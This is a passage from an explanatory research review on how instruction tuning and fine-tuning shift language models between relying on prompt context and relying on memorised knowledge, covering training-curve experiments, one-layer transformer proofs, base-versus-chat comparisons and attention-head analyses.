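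Newer models follow such instructions much better, at least when the document is a single blunt sentence, as in Jeripity Venkata's tests. But Goyal and colleagues show two ChatGPT models failing to follow them. One, o1-mini, answered Kahlo when the article it was told to rely on supported Klimt. Goyal and colleagues selected these individual conversations, which show that the failure could happen in 2024 but not how often it did.

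Context reliance also rose and then fell on the three test sets when the researchers trained all the weights of Llama2-7B on TULU, so the fall was not an artefact of LoRA. They state that the result doesn't depend on LoRA's rank, but the only evidence they present is this comparison between rank 128 and full fine-tuning.

Chat formatting may play a larger part. Goyal and colleagues tested each model in the prompt format of its instruction set, which for TULU includes markers such as "user" and "assistant". Wang and colleagues found that such formatting can hide an ability a model still has. They planted a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park in a long, irrelevant text and asked eight open models from five families to find it, testing the base and official instruction-tuned version of each. Most of the tuned versions made more errors than their base models with the chat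 format, and far fewer errors without it. For example, Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92% of the key words with the format and 96% without it.

That test involves no conflict with memory, so it can't show directly what happened in the training runs. It does suggest testing every checkpoint both with and without the chat format. If context reliance fell only with the chat format, the model would have learned a different behaviour for conversations and kept its earlier behaviour for plain text.

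### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

All three models date from 2023, and no later study seems to have repeated these training curves on newer ones. No one seems to have varied the learning rate systematically either. Goyal and colleagues considered two rates, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and chose between them by benchmark average. More rates are worth testing because, in the toy experiments by Luo and colleagues, a fast and a slow effect of fine-tuning responded differently to the learning rate. If the same is true of the rise and the fall here, a lower rate could change the peak's height as well as its timing.

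Kim and colleagues measured the closest independent curve by training a small transformer from scratch and testing it every 100 steps. Its training text described 50,000 invented people. Each document gave a person's details twice in different words, and in 1% of cases a detail in the opening paragraph was wrong. Early in training, the model followed a passage that contradicted what it had learned about a person. As its recall improved, it shifted towards answering from memory. A model trained on documents without errors kept following the passage, even for facts it recalled confidently.

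By the end of the run with 1% errors, the model had also become bad at reading, answering only 31.5% of questions correctly from passages about people it had never encountered. Part of its apparent preference for memory was therefore probably an inability to use the passage. In a version where some people appeared much more often than others, the model answered 84% of such questions correctly. It still came to prefer memory for the people it had seen most, but kept following the passage for the rarest people.

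Kim and colleagues' curve resembles the one for Llama2-7B, but the cause may be different. Their model was learning the disputed facts during the run, which strengthened its stored answers. Llama2-7B had learned who painted the Mona Lisa long before instruction tuning began. Their small model is good evidence that a model can rely more on context early in a run and more on memory later, but weaker evidence that instruction tuning causes this shift in a modern model.

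Studies of newer models mostly test them only after training ends. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned base models and gave them the sandwich test. After training on ShareGPT, Llama-2-7B recalled 34% of the key words and the newer Llama-3-8B recalled 90%. After training on UltraChat, they recalled 98.5% and 100%. The newer model kept more of its ability to find text in the prompt, but the test again included no conflicts between the prompt and the model's training, and no measurements during fine-tuning.

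Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, did include conflicts, and their result seems at first to contradict the passage-only control. They used LoRA to fine-tune five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the right subject. Models trained with more relevant documents were more easily misled afterwards by documents supporting a wrong answer, and they also did worse when given no documents.

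Training with useful passages made Qwen3 models rely more on context, whereas training Llama2-7B only on examples with passages did not stop its context reliance from falling. But Uzunoglu and colleagues compared finished models trained with different documents, while Goyal and colleagues compared one model with its own earlier peak. A Qwen3 model's context reliance could peak and then fall during training, yet still end higher than that of a model trained with irrelevant documents. The exam questions are also difficult, so the relevant documents probably supplied information that the models couldn't recall, which would make many of the examples context-critical. Saving checkpoints during the Qwen3 runs and testing each one on the misleading documents would show whether those models' context reliance also peaks and then falls.

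## Why does that reliance rise and then fall?

Goyal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a change in which training examples cause most of the model's error. Early in instruction tuning, the model does worst on context-critical examples, which it can't answer from memory, and it improves on them by paying more attention to the context. Once it answers those well, most of the remaining error comes from examples it can also answer from memory, and reducing that error moves its attention back to what it has stored. They prove a version of this for a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with only one layer and one attention head.

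### A model that reads three tokens

The model's input is [c, s, r]: a context, a subject and a relation. A passage naming Bangkok as Thailand's capital, followed by a question about that capital, becomes [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. The model scores every possible answer by adding up what each token contributes:

z = σ_c v(c) + σ_s v(s) + σ_r v(r).

Here v(c), v(s) and v(r) are lists of scores, one score per possible answer, that come from the context token, the subject and the relation, respectively. The attention weights σ_c, σ_s and σ_r add up to 1 and set how much each list counts. The value matrix, W_V, determines the lists, and the key-query matrix, W_KQ, determines the weights. Parametric knowledge is in v(s). If the model has learned Thailand's capital, the token "Thailand" alone gives Bangkok a high score.

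In a knowledge conflict such as [Herat, Afghanistan, capital], the context favours Herat and the subject favours Kabul. The paper assumes that the relation token gets no attention, so σ_s = 1 − σ_c. The gap between the two answers' scores, which decides the outcome of a conflict, is then

z_c − z_a = σ_c g_c − σ_s g_s,

where g_c is how far the context token raises Herat above an unrelated answer, and g_s is how far the subject token raises Kabul. Suppose, purely for illustration, that g_c is 4 and g_s is 6. With attention split equally the gap is −1, and Herat wins 27% of the time against Kabul. If 80% of the attention moves to the context, Herat wins 88% of the time, and if that share falls back to 55%, Herat wins 38%. The model has neither learned nor forgotten anything about Afghanistan along the way.

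### Three kinds of training example

For a context-critical example, v(s) gives every answer the same score. The model has no stored information about Emmy, so in [violin, Emmy, instrument] only the context helps it predict the answer.

For a non-context-critical example, such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital], the context and the stored answer agree. The proof also assumes that the model would answer more accurately from memory than from the context. Its probability of giving the right answer using only v(s), δ_M, must be more than twice δ_C, its probability of doing so using only v(c). This could be true of a base model that has not yet learned to copy from its prompt, even though the context token is the answer. The assumption matters because if the model answered at least as accurately from the context as from memory, no example with a passage would move attention towards the subject.

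The remaining kind is pure recall, [Thailand, capital], with no context at all.

When training takes a step to reduce the error on one example with a passage, the push on attention to the context is proportional to

σ_c σ_s × (v_a(c) − v_a(s)) × (1 − p),

where v_a(c) and v_a(s) are the scores the two tokens give the correct answer, and p is the probability the model currently gives that answer. The product σ_c σ_s is largest when attention is evenly split and shrinks towards zero when nearly all of it is on one token. The difference in scores sets the direction. It is positive for Emmy, where the context is the better guide, and negative for Thailand, where memory is. The last factor is the remaining error, so an example that the model already answers with near certainty has little effect.

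### What the paper proves

Proposition 1 covers fine-tuning on a mixture of the two kinds of example that have a passage, with at least as many context-critical ones as others. Training changes only the attention, and the value matrix stays frozen. Write G_C for the push on attention to context tokens in general, and G_S for the push on attention to subjects. Then there is some learning rate for which

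G_C > 0 and G_S < 0 at the first step, but G_C < 0 and G_S > 0 at the second.

This generalization depends on another assumption, that the vectors representing all context tokens share a common direction and those representing all subjects share a different one. A training step that raises attention to "violin" as context therefore also raises attention to "Herat", so training on some facts changes how the model handles others. This fits the finding that context reliance still fell after the researchers removed examples about countries. But the paper assumes these shared directions without deriving them.

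Theorem 1 applies this to a conflict about a fact the model memorised in pretraining, where the context answer did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Let M be the probability of the context answer divided by the combined probability of the context and memory answers, which is the same quantity as sigmoid(z_c − z_a). After zero, one and two steps,

M(1) > M(0) and M(1) > M(2).

The theorem does not determine whether M(2) is above or below M(0), so it is consistent with Llama2-7B ending slightly above its starting point on TULU.

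Proposition 2 covers training data with pure recall examples added. At the first step, each one increases G_S and leaves G_C unchanged, so recall examples should make a fall worse. But the fall does not require them, which is consistent with the run in which every example had some input text.

In Proposition 3, the value matrix is no longer frozen. After one step, the probability that v(s) alone gives to the right answer rises for context-critical examples, so "Emmy" alone makes "violin" more likely. As the model memorises such examples, it depends less on their passages, and the examples become non-context-critical. This is one way repeated examples could deepen the fall in the second epoch.

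### A numerical illustration

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and each group's pull on attention equals its size times its average remaining error, 1 − p. This ignores differences in the other two factors.

Of the 1,000 examples, 500 are context-critical. Early in training, the model gives their answers a probability of 0.05, and it gives the answers to the other 500 a probability of 0.60 because it partly remembers them. The pull towards the context is 500 × 0.95 = 475, and the pull towards memory is 500 × 0.40 = 200. Later, the probabilities reach 0.97 and 0.90. The pull towards the context is then 500 × 0.03 = 15 and the pull towards memory is 500 × 0.10 = 50, so attention moves back towards memory. The net pull is now 35 instead of 275, which would make the fall slower than the rise.

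The direction reverses when the two pulls are equal:

n_C (1 − p_C) = n_M (1 − p_M),

where n_C and n_M are the sizes of the context-critical group and the other group. The table keeps the same probabilities and changes the mix.

| Context-critical examples | Other examples | Early net pull | Later net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 130 towards memory | 74 towards memory |
| 500 | 500 | 275 towards context | 35 towards memory |
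| 600 | 400 | 410 towards context | 22 towards memory |
| 600 | 150 | 510 towards context | 3 towards context |

The last row shows the dataset from the row above with 250 of its 1,000 examples removed, all non-context-critical. If the model is at 0.90 on the examples it partly remembers, the pull reverses when the model reaches 0.93 on the context-critical examples in the unfiltered data, but only at 0.975 in the filtered data. So removing a quarter of the data, as Goyal and colleagues did with Alpaca, could plausibly delay the fall beyond the end of a run. With few enough context-critical examples, as in the top row, reliance doesn't rise at all.

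### How far the proof supports the explanation

The illustration follows the paper's informal account, but the formal proof derives the reversal differently. With the value matrix frozen, the model's probability of answering correctly is always at most δ_C, which is below one half, on context-critical examples and at least δ_C on the others, which have a second and better clue. The model in the theorem therefore can't go through a stage with probabilities of 0.97 on the context-critical examples and 0.90 on the others. The first step even makes its answers on the others worse, because it moves attention away from the better clue.

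In the proof, the pull reverses because of the attention product, σ_c σ_s. A large enough first step moves almost all the attention on context-critical examples to the context, so the product for those examples falls to nearly zero and they have little further effect. Attention shifts slightly less on the other examples, so their product stays larger. The difference between the two groups' shifts is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the learning rate needed to satisfy the proof's final inequality grows roughly in proportion to n. The inequality is only a sufficient condition, and the reversal might happen at lower rates, but two very large steps are a poor model of a run with hundreds of small ones.

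The theorem shows that ordinary gradient descent on this kind of data can produce a rise and fall, but not that shrinking errors on the context-critical examples caused the fall in Llama2-7B. The filtering experiments are better evidence for that cause, since they changed the data a real model was trained on and the fall mostly went away. A more direct test would record the error on each group of examples throughout a real training run. If the informal account is right, the total error on the context-critical group should drop below that of the other group at about the time context reliance peaks.

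*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion about fine-tuning, also through a proof about a one-layer model. It shows that one or two gradient steps can teach an attention-only model to use examples in its prompt to work out which stored attribute of a new subject to recall, with perfect accuracy under certain assumptions about the data. In that task, the prompt indicates what to look up in memory, so prompt and memory don't compete. Both proofs cover very short training, and their conclusions differ largely because the training data reinforce different behavior.

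Wang and colleagues offer a rival explanation for real models. They attribute the loss of context awareness to a bias towards the different roles in a chat, which appears when the prompt uses the chat format. They think this bias comes from instruction data in which few requests depend on the user's text, so the model learns to give that text less weight. This bias alone would produce a steady decline, so the early rise would need another cause, such as the model learning to answer questions at all.

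Their count also fits poorly with the one-layer account. Proposition 1 requires at least half of the examples to be context-critical, but their measure finds far fewer in UltraChat, and context reliance generally rose at first there too. Their measure may miss many context-critical examples, or each one may have a much larger effect than the illustration allows. The early rise may also have little to do with either group of examples.

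### Does attention follow the same curve?

Goyal and colleagues also measured attention in Llama2-7B while training it on Alpaca. On the test of invented world events, the model's attention to the passage, averaged over all its layers, rose and then fell, as the one-layer account predicts. They rightly make no causal claim from this.

In a network with many layers, early layers copy information from the passage into the positions of later words, including the words of the question. Attention to the question in a later layer may therefore carry information from the passage, so a drop in direct attention to the passage needn't mean that the model uses it less. An average over layers can also hide a few heads that account for most of the model's use of the passage. To avoid this second problem, Uzunoglu and colleagues reported, for each layer, the head that attended most to the documents. In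 their finished Qwen3 models, training with relevant documents increased this attention, mainly in the middle layers.

To get causal evidence about which parts of a deep network matter, they also fine-tuned three of the smaller Qwen3 models, updating either only the attention heads or only the feed-forward networks, which researchers associate with stored facts. Each question came with eight relevant documents. Updating only attention made the models more accurate with supporting documents but easier to mislead with false ones. Updating only the feed-forward networks made them more accurate with no documents and less affected by misleading ones. This roughly matches the division between W_KQ and W_V in the one-layer model. Again, though, they compared only finished models.

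Goyal and colleagues tried a related restriction during instruction tuning. They trained only the query and key matrices, which set the attention, to stop the model from storing new facts in its value matrix, as Proposition 3 describes. Context reliance improved on the invented world events but not on the altered biographies or the changed quotations, and the restriction can also lower benchmark scores. Storing new facts may therefore contribute to the fall in some cases, but preventing it doesn't always help. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which predicts a fall even when the value matrix is frozen.

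### Small transformers that stop learning from context

Separate research on small transformers trained from scratch has found that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new rule from examples in the prompt, rises and falls in a similar way. Learning a rule from examples differs from relying on a passage, but these experiments allow much closer control over what training rewards, and one of their tests closely resembles a knowledge conflict.

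In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels and then a third character to label, which always matched one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label of the matching example or recall the label it had learned. To see which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training the model followed the swapped labels, and much later it gave the labels it had learned.

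The strategy that took over still worked only if the remembered label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong character. When the label was missing, the model did barely better than chance. If language models behave similarly, an answer from memory in a conflict test could also depend on text in the prompt. Kortukov and colleagues found a possible example, where models were more likely to keep an old answer if it also appeared in the document.

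The two strategies used many of the same parts of the network. In both, the second layer copied a label from the prompt, and the first layer determined which one. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. Sharing these parts also helped the context strategy appear. On data where labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only the context strategy could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when given the second layer from a network that had ended up using remembered labels. But when a network had fully memorized the labels first, further training on the original data never produced the context strategy.

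Every training prompt in this experiment resembles a non-context-critical example, because the prompt and the remembered labels both give the right answer. Context use still rose first, so Goyal and colleagues' explanation, that the rise comes from examples only the context can answer, can't apply here. Singh and colleagues think context use rises first because models learn to copy from a matching example faster than they learn thousands of labels, and falls later because remembered labels eventually work better. One reason they work better is that the example in the prompt is a different drawing of the same character.

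They captured this in a simple mathematical model with the loss

(L_context + μ) × L_memory + competition,

where each L is the remaining error of one strategy and the last term penalises using both. If μ is positive, the context strategy can never bring the loss to zero by itself, so the slower memory strategy wins in the end. If μ is zero, the context strategy gets there first and stays. To test this, the researchers made the example in the prompt the very same drawing as the one to be labelled, which removed the disadvantage of matching. The context strategy then persisted. In a 12-layer model the same change gave a preference for context that showed no sign of declining.

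Architecture also affects this reliance on context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduces the early rise and gradual decline on the same kind of character task. Models that reuse their layers, or that start shallow and gain layers during training, learned from context earlier than an ordinary 12-layer model and relied on it more.

### Tasks where the order is reversed

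In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to predict the height of a wave at one position from ten other points on the wave. The wave's size and position drifted during training. At first the model mostly predicted from a wave stored in its weights, and later it learned to fit the points in the prompt. When they trained the same kind of model on a character task with fixed labels, it shifted in the opposite direction, from relying on its prompt to relying on its weights.

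They explain the order by how hard each strategy is to learn. A single wave is easy to store, but to fit a new wave to ten points, the model has to carry out a form of regression inside its layers. With characters, matching two drawings is easy, while memorising 1,623 labels is slow. To compare the difficulty, they trained models in conditions that strongly favoured one strategy and added up the loss over 50,000 steps. In both tasks, models first used the strategy with the lower total loss.

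They then directly varied how much the model had to memorise. With labels that almost never changed and prompts that were right 95% of the time, a model trained on all 1,623 characters relied more on the context from early on. When they cut the number of characters to 100, the model relied on memory at first and later switched to the context. This is a convincing test of the explanation for whether a model starts with memory or context, because only the amount to memorise changed.

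By the end of training, the model relied more on memory if the labels were stable and more on the prompt if prompts were reliable, especially when the labels kept changing. When the prompts were always right, the model still relied mainly on them after 50,000 steps, even with labels that never changed. Longer training might have changed that, since reliance on the prompt took much longer to decline in larger models in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

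*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the same fading less optimistically. It attributes general use of the context to underfitting, meaning the model hasn't yet fully fitted its training data. A model trained on a limited set of tasks is always moving towards memorising them, and it approximates the general solution on the way. On this view, longer training should make the model rely on its weights over the context whenever memorising gives the lowest training error. This is compatible with the cases above where use of the context persisted, if memorising offered no further gain in those cases.

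*Contrast Matters* (2026) tracked how well models learned from context as they were fine-tuned with examples in their prompts. This ability faded quickly when the examples were random, but stayed about the same or improved when the examples were similar to the target or deliberately contrasted with it.

More training can therefore strengthen a model's reliance on either its weights or its prompt. Early on, it tends to strengthen reliance on whichever is easier to learn to use, and later on whichever still reduces the training error. The coffee-machine company's handbook gives the same return period in every document that mentions it, so extra epochs on it don't teach the model to read a return period from its prompt. If the company instead trained on customer questions that each came with a different return period, the model could not do well by remembering "30 days", and extra training would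 be more likely to strengthen its use of the prompt.

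## Do finished chat models trust the prompt more or less than their base models?

The coffee-machine company probably fine-tuned a finished chat model, not a base model, so the developer's training had already changed how the model treats its prompt. Results conflict in studies that compare chat models with their base versions: some find that this training makes models rely more on the prompt, and others find that it makes them rely more on memory.

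### Shifts in both directions

Kim and colleagues tested two base models, Pythia-6.9B and Olmo-7B, before and after instruction tuning on TULU. The prompt gave a false capital for a real country and asked for the capital. Pythia answered with the false capital 5% of the time before tuning and 78% afterwards, while its answers from memory fell from 87% to 18%. Olmo answered with the false capital 39% of the time before tuning and 72% afterwards. Kim and colleagues suggest that instruction data usually reward a model for sticking to the text it is given.

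Pandere and colleagues found the opposite in three newer and smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They stated a falsehood in one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", then repeated the sentence without its last word for the model to complete. The base versions gave the false answer from the prompt in 65% to 87% of cases, and the instruction-tuned versions did so in 22% to 37%. When a longer passage supported the falsehood, the gap nearly disappeared, and every version followed the passage at least 88% of the time.

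Fouilhé and colleagues found both increases and decreases in trust in the prompt in one study. The table combines some of their results with results from the other two papers, ordered by how often the base model followed a short false statement.

| Model and type of tuning | Study | Context answers, base | Context answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, TULU | Kim and colleagues | 5% | 78% |
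| Olmo-7B, TULU | Kim and colleagues | 39% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fouilhé and colleagues | 39% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | Fouilhé and colleagues | 40% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Pandere and colleagues | 65% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pandere and colleagues | 68% | 26% |
| Ministral-3-14B, Instruct | Fouilhé and colleagues | 73% | 44% |
| Ministral-3-14B, Reasoning | Fouilhé and colleagues | 73% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Pandere and colleagues | 87% | 37% |
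| Qwen3-0.6B | Fouilhé and colleagues | 89% | 76% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the studies used different facts and questions. Kim and colleagues asked only about capitals, while 70% of Pandere and colleagues' prompts for Llama and Qwen were about which sport an athlete plays.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test that mostly supports the finding that tuning makes models rely more on memory. The researchers expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each, from a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") to a report of what someone's brother believes. They then asked each model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one, and counted only consistent pairs of replies. Base models were usually at least as easily swayed as their tuned versions. Llama-3.2-3B, which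 Pandere and colleagues also tested, showed one of the largest gaps between the two versions.

The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the false claims 18.1% more often than its base version. Fouilhé and colleagues found a shift in the same direction for that model: its memory answers fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six kinds of fact. Two tests therefore agree about Llama-3.2-3B and two agree about Qwen3-8B, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the models themselves. Du and colleagues explain the general trend by saying that tuning teaches models to attend more to instructions in the prompt, but that would predict more context answers after tuning, not fewer.

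Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's accuracy falls when its prompt contains a false statement, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in its prompt, whether or not they are relevant. The false statements cut the accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B to 22% and that of the tuned version to 55%. Both versions scored 79% without them, so the tuned model's smaller loss doesn't come from knowing more of the answers.

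Across three model families, tuning reduced the average damage by 40% to 70% but never removed it. That average covers prompts containing a false statement, an irrelevant true statement, or the model's own earlier answer. For false statements alone, the reduction was 45% to 58%.

However, tuning barely changed the underlying boost. Putting a sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens roughly eight times as likely in both the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but the sentence was less likely to make the tuned model answer incorrectly. Tuning may strengthen the right answer, z_a in the earlier formula, without weakening the prompt's effect. This is a guess, because Liu and Chu measured the boost on whole sentences and not on the two competing answers.

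### What could explain the disagreement?

The wording of the false claim has been tested most directly. The gap in Pandere and colleagues' experiment nearly vanished with a longer passage, so tuning seems to have reduced their models' trust in bare assertions more than their trust in prompts in general. This could be a problem for the coffee-machine company, whose new rule may well be one short sentence.

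Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) provide some evidence about how tuning produces this preference. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, they tracked which passages four models used as instruction tuning progressed. Supervised tuning on example responses made the models more likely to use passages that were fluent and shared words with the question. It also made them favour shorter passages, which fits less well with resistance to a single sentence. A text's fluency and its support for a claim may have separate effects.

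But a good passage doesn't close the gap between base and chat models in every family. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the three Ministral-3 base models followed a coherent false passage 97% of the time, while the Instruct versions did so only 71% to 76% of the time. The wording of the passage also can't explain why tuning made Kim and colleagues' models follow the prompt more, since a better passage reduced the gap in Pandere and colleagues' study but did not reverse it.

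The wording of the question might explain a reversal. Pandere and colleagues' short prompts ended in an unfinished sentence, while their longer ones ended with a question, the word "Answer:" and the start of an answer, so the question format changed along with the passage. Kim and colleagues used a question-and-answer format throughout. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the tuned Qwen3-14B never answered from memory in that format, but did so 71% of the time when it had to complete a phrase such as "The capital of Poland is". A researcher could conclude that tuning had made this model follow its prompt or stick to its training, depending on the format.

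A question-and-answer format doesn't always lead models to follow the prompt, though. With that format, the Ministral-3 Instruct models gave the memory answer on capitals 41 percentage points more often than their base versions. Putting Kim and colleagues' questions to Pandere and colleagues' models, and vice versa, would test the effect of format directly, but nobody seems to have done this. Question format is therefore only a partly tested explanation.

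Chat formatting is a weaker explanation, because the studies by Pandere and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues both left it out and still found effects in different directions. Leaving it out does limit what they can show about chat models in normal use. For example, Jeripity Venkata's five finished models followed a lone contradicting sentence in 85% to 99% of conversations, compared with 22% to 37% for Pandere and colleagues' tuned models. Those five models are also much larger and answered different questions, so the difference can't be attributed to formatting alone.

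### More training, or different training?

The studies may also disagree because their models had different amounts of post-training. Kim and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned on one collection, while companies usually train released chat models in several stages. Goyal and colleagues found that context reliance can rise and then fall within one training run, so Kim and colleagues may have tested their models near the peak and others after the fall. This is conjecture, because Kim and colleagues report results only from before and after tuning.

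The two studies that followed a model through several stages offer little support for it. Wangsajaya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and tested it repeatedly on several question sets, including Goyal and colleagues' conflict questions. On the two sets with false passages, the model gave the passage's answer around 80% to 90% of the time throughout supervised tuning and the preference training that followed. A modest fall could fit within that range, but not one as large as the 25-point fall in Llama2-7B.

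*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared four public versions of OLMo-2-7B. The base model failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 cases. Supervised tuning reduced the failures to 58, and the two later stages reduced them only slightly further, to 49 and then 48. The prompts in these tests didn't contradict what the model had learned in training, so the later stages could still have changed which of the two it preferred when they conflict. In a separate model, trained by reinforcement learning to write code, recall from the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

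The kind of post-training probably matters more than the amount. The best evidence comes from Ministral-3, whose developer released two tuned versions at each size. Fouilhé and colleagues compared both with the same base model on identical prompts, so neither the prompts nor the base model can explain differences between the two. On questions about capitals, the Instruct versions gave the memory answer 41 percentage points more often than the base models, and the Reasoning versions gave it 14 points less often. It is unknown what in the training caused this difference, and the ten-token limit on replies may have affected the Reasoning versions more.

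Averages can also hide large differences between models in the same family. On questions about who wrote a book, tuning lowered the share of answers Qwen3-8B gave from memory by 60 points but raised Qwen3-14B's share by 7. A company that chose a model because its family tends to follow the prompt could therefore be wrong about how the size it chose behaves.

The starting point might matter too. In the table, the four base models that followed the prompt least all followed it more as chat models, while most of the others followed it less. A model that starts near either extreme, such as 5% or 89%, has more room to move towards the middle than away from it. But the two versions of Ministral-3-14B both started at 73% and moved in opposite directions, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has tested its effect by tuning several base models on the same data and checking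 whether the size of the shift depends on where each began.

How often the base model follows the prompt also depends heavily on the test. Kim and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues both asked about capitals, but the base Pythia-6.9B gave the context answer 5% of the time in the first test and preferred it in 54% of prompts in the second. If Kim and colleagues had measured 54% before tuning and still 78% afterwards, the rise would have been 24 points instead of 73. The choice of countries may explain part of the gap between the two tests. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the same model answered from memory in 10% of cases for the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 65% for the most-mentioned tenth. A short list of well-known countries would therefore make the model seem much more reliant on memory than a list of 218 would.

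### Memory heads and context heads

Pandere and colleagues also examined their models' attention heads to see what tuning had changed. When the prompt includes the claim that Messi plays basketball, some heads in the later layers, called context heads, mainly raise the score of "basketball", the answer in the prompt. Memory heads mainly raise the score of "soccer", the answer the model learned in training. The most influential heads often raise both scores to some degree.

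Pandere and colleagues tested whether tuning builds a new mechanism for handling conflicts, which they call rewiring, or only adjusts the old one, which they call gating. Rewiring should change which heads matter, while gating should change only how strongly the same heads matter. For each head, they calculated how much a small change in its output would alter the gap between the two answers' scores. They then compared the ten heads with the largest effects in each base model with the top ten in its tuned version.

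Overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists of ten that share eight heads contain twelve different heads, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Sharing nine gives 9/11, or 0.82. Averaged over the context heads and the memory heads, the overlap was 0.60 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma. The overlap between two random lists would rarely exceed 0.05. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to count a value above 0.6 as preserving the heads and one below 0.3 as replacing them, so Qwen only just counted as preserving them.

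Most heads also kept their roles, and only two or three in each family switched between favouring memory and favouring context. The connections between components changed more. The overlap among the 50 most important was 0.39 to 0.61, but it stayed above the 0.3 threshold in all three families.

To test whether these heads cause the model's choice, which overlap alone can't show, Pandere and colleagues changed the heads' outputs and measured context reliance again. They amplified the outputs of the top context heads, replaced them with their average, or set them to zero, then did the same for the top memory heads. They tried all six changes in six model versions, and context reliance moved in the direction they had predicted in all 36 tests. For example, it fell when they weakened context heads and rose when they weakened memory heads.

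The 36 results are not all independent, because replacing a head's output with its average and setting it to zero are two versions of the same test. The comparison with random heads is more convincing. Replacing the outputs of five context heads with their averages lowered context reliance by 31 percentage points in the base Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Doing the same to five random heads from the same part of the network changed it by about 3 points or less on average.

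The drops were smaller in the tuned models, but those models gave fewer context answers to begin with. As a share of each model's original context answers, the drops look similar.

| Context answers lost when five context heads are averaged out | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 95% | 92% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights existing heads. The same heads in the upper half of the network matter after tuning, and they mostly keep their roles, yet the model's answers change a great deal. Reweighting would also be consistent with the opposite shift that Kim and colleagues found, because tuning could strengthen the context heads in one model and weaken them in another. If the conclusion is right, methods for adjusting these heads in a base model should also work on its chat version.

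### How strong is the evidence for reweighting?

Pandere and colleagues did not test whether changes in the heads' strength caused the fall in context reliance, which in Llama went from 68% to 26%. The fall could instead come from earlier layers sending different information to heads that have hardly changed. To test this, researchers could copy the heads' outputs from the base model into the tuned one and see whether it goes back to answering from the context. Pandere and colleagues leave such cross-model tests to future work.

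The study covered only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and single-token answers, which excluded every question about book authors and company founders. It compared released models and didn't observe training. Whether a head counts as a "memory head" or a "context head" may also depend on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

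Strengthening context heads doesn't always make a model favor its prompt, either. Kim and colleagues doubled the output of these heads in two of their small transformers and asked about people who appeared often in the training text. The share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 70% to 82% in a model trained on documents without errors, and from 2% to 18% in one trained on documents with a few contradictions. The second model's learned preference for memory was too strong for the change to reverse.

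Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model in several ways, including on examples whose passages contradicted its memory. Before and after training, they disabled each of its 336 attention heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most when a passage and the model's memory conflicted. In the versions they examined, seven or eight of the original eight were still in the top eight after training. None of the original eight was among the top heads for a similar task that required only recall, so the overlap wasn't just due to a few heads mattering for every task.

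They also found that a pattern of internal activity present before training controlled much of what training added. They took the model's average activity when it followed the prompt and subtracted its average when it followed memory. Adding this difference to the original model's activity raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to 57%, compared with 46% for a random pattern of the same size. Subtracting it from the activity of the model trained on conflicts reduced that share to 27%, compared with 67% for a random pattern. Interventions this strong also damage the model's writing, so part of the drop may come from general disruption, but random patterns of the same size had much less effect.

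Gupta and Gupta started from an instruction-tuned model. Their results show that further fine-tuning can reuse the heads a chat model already has, but they don't show that the original training from base model to chat model worked the same way. The coffee-machine company is adding training to a finished chat model, which is the step Gupta and Gupta studied, so their results are relevant to it.

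## Which training data push a model towards the prompt, and which towards memory?

The coffee-machine company can't change how the developer trained its chat model, but it can choose the data for its own fine-tuning. The same number of training steps can make a model follow its prompt more or less often, depending on what the examples contain. The clearest evidence comes from the experiments with 50,000 invented people, in which Kim and colleagues varied one property of the training text at a time.

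### Repeated facts, wrong facts and rare facts

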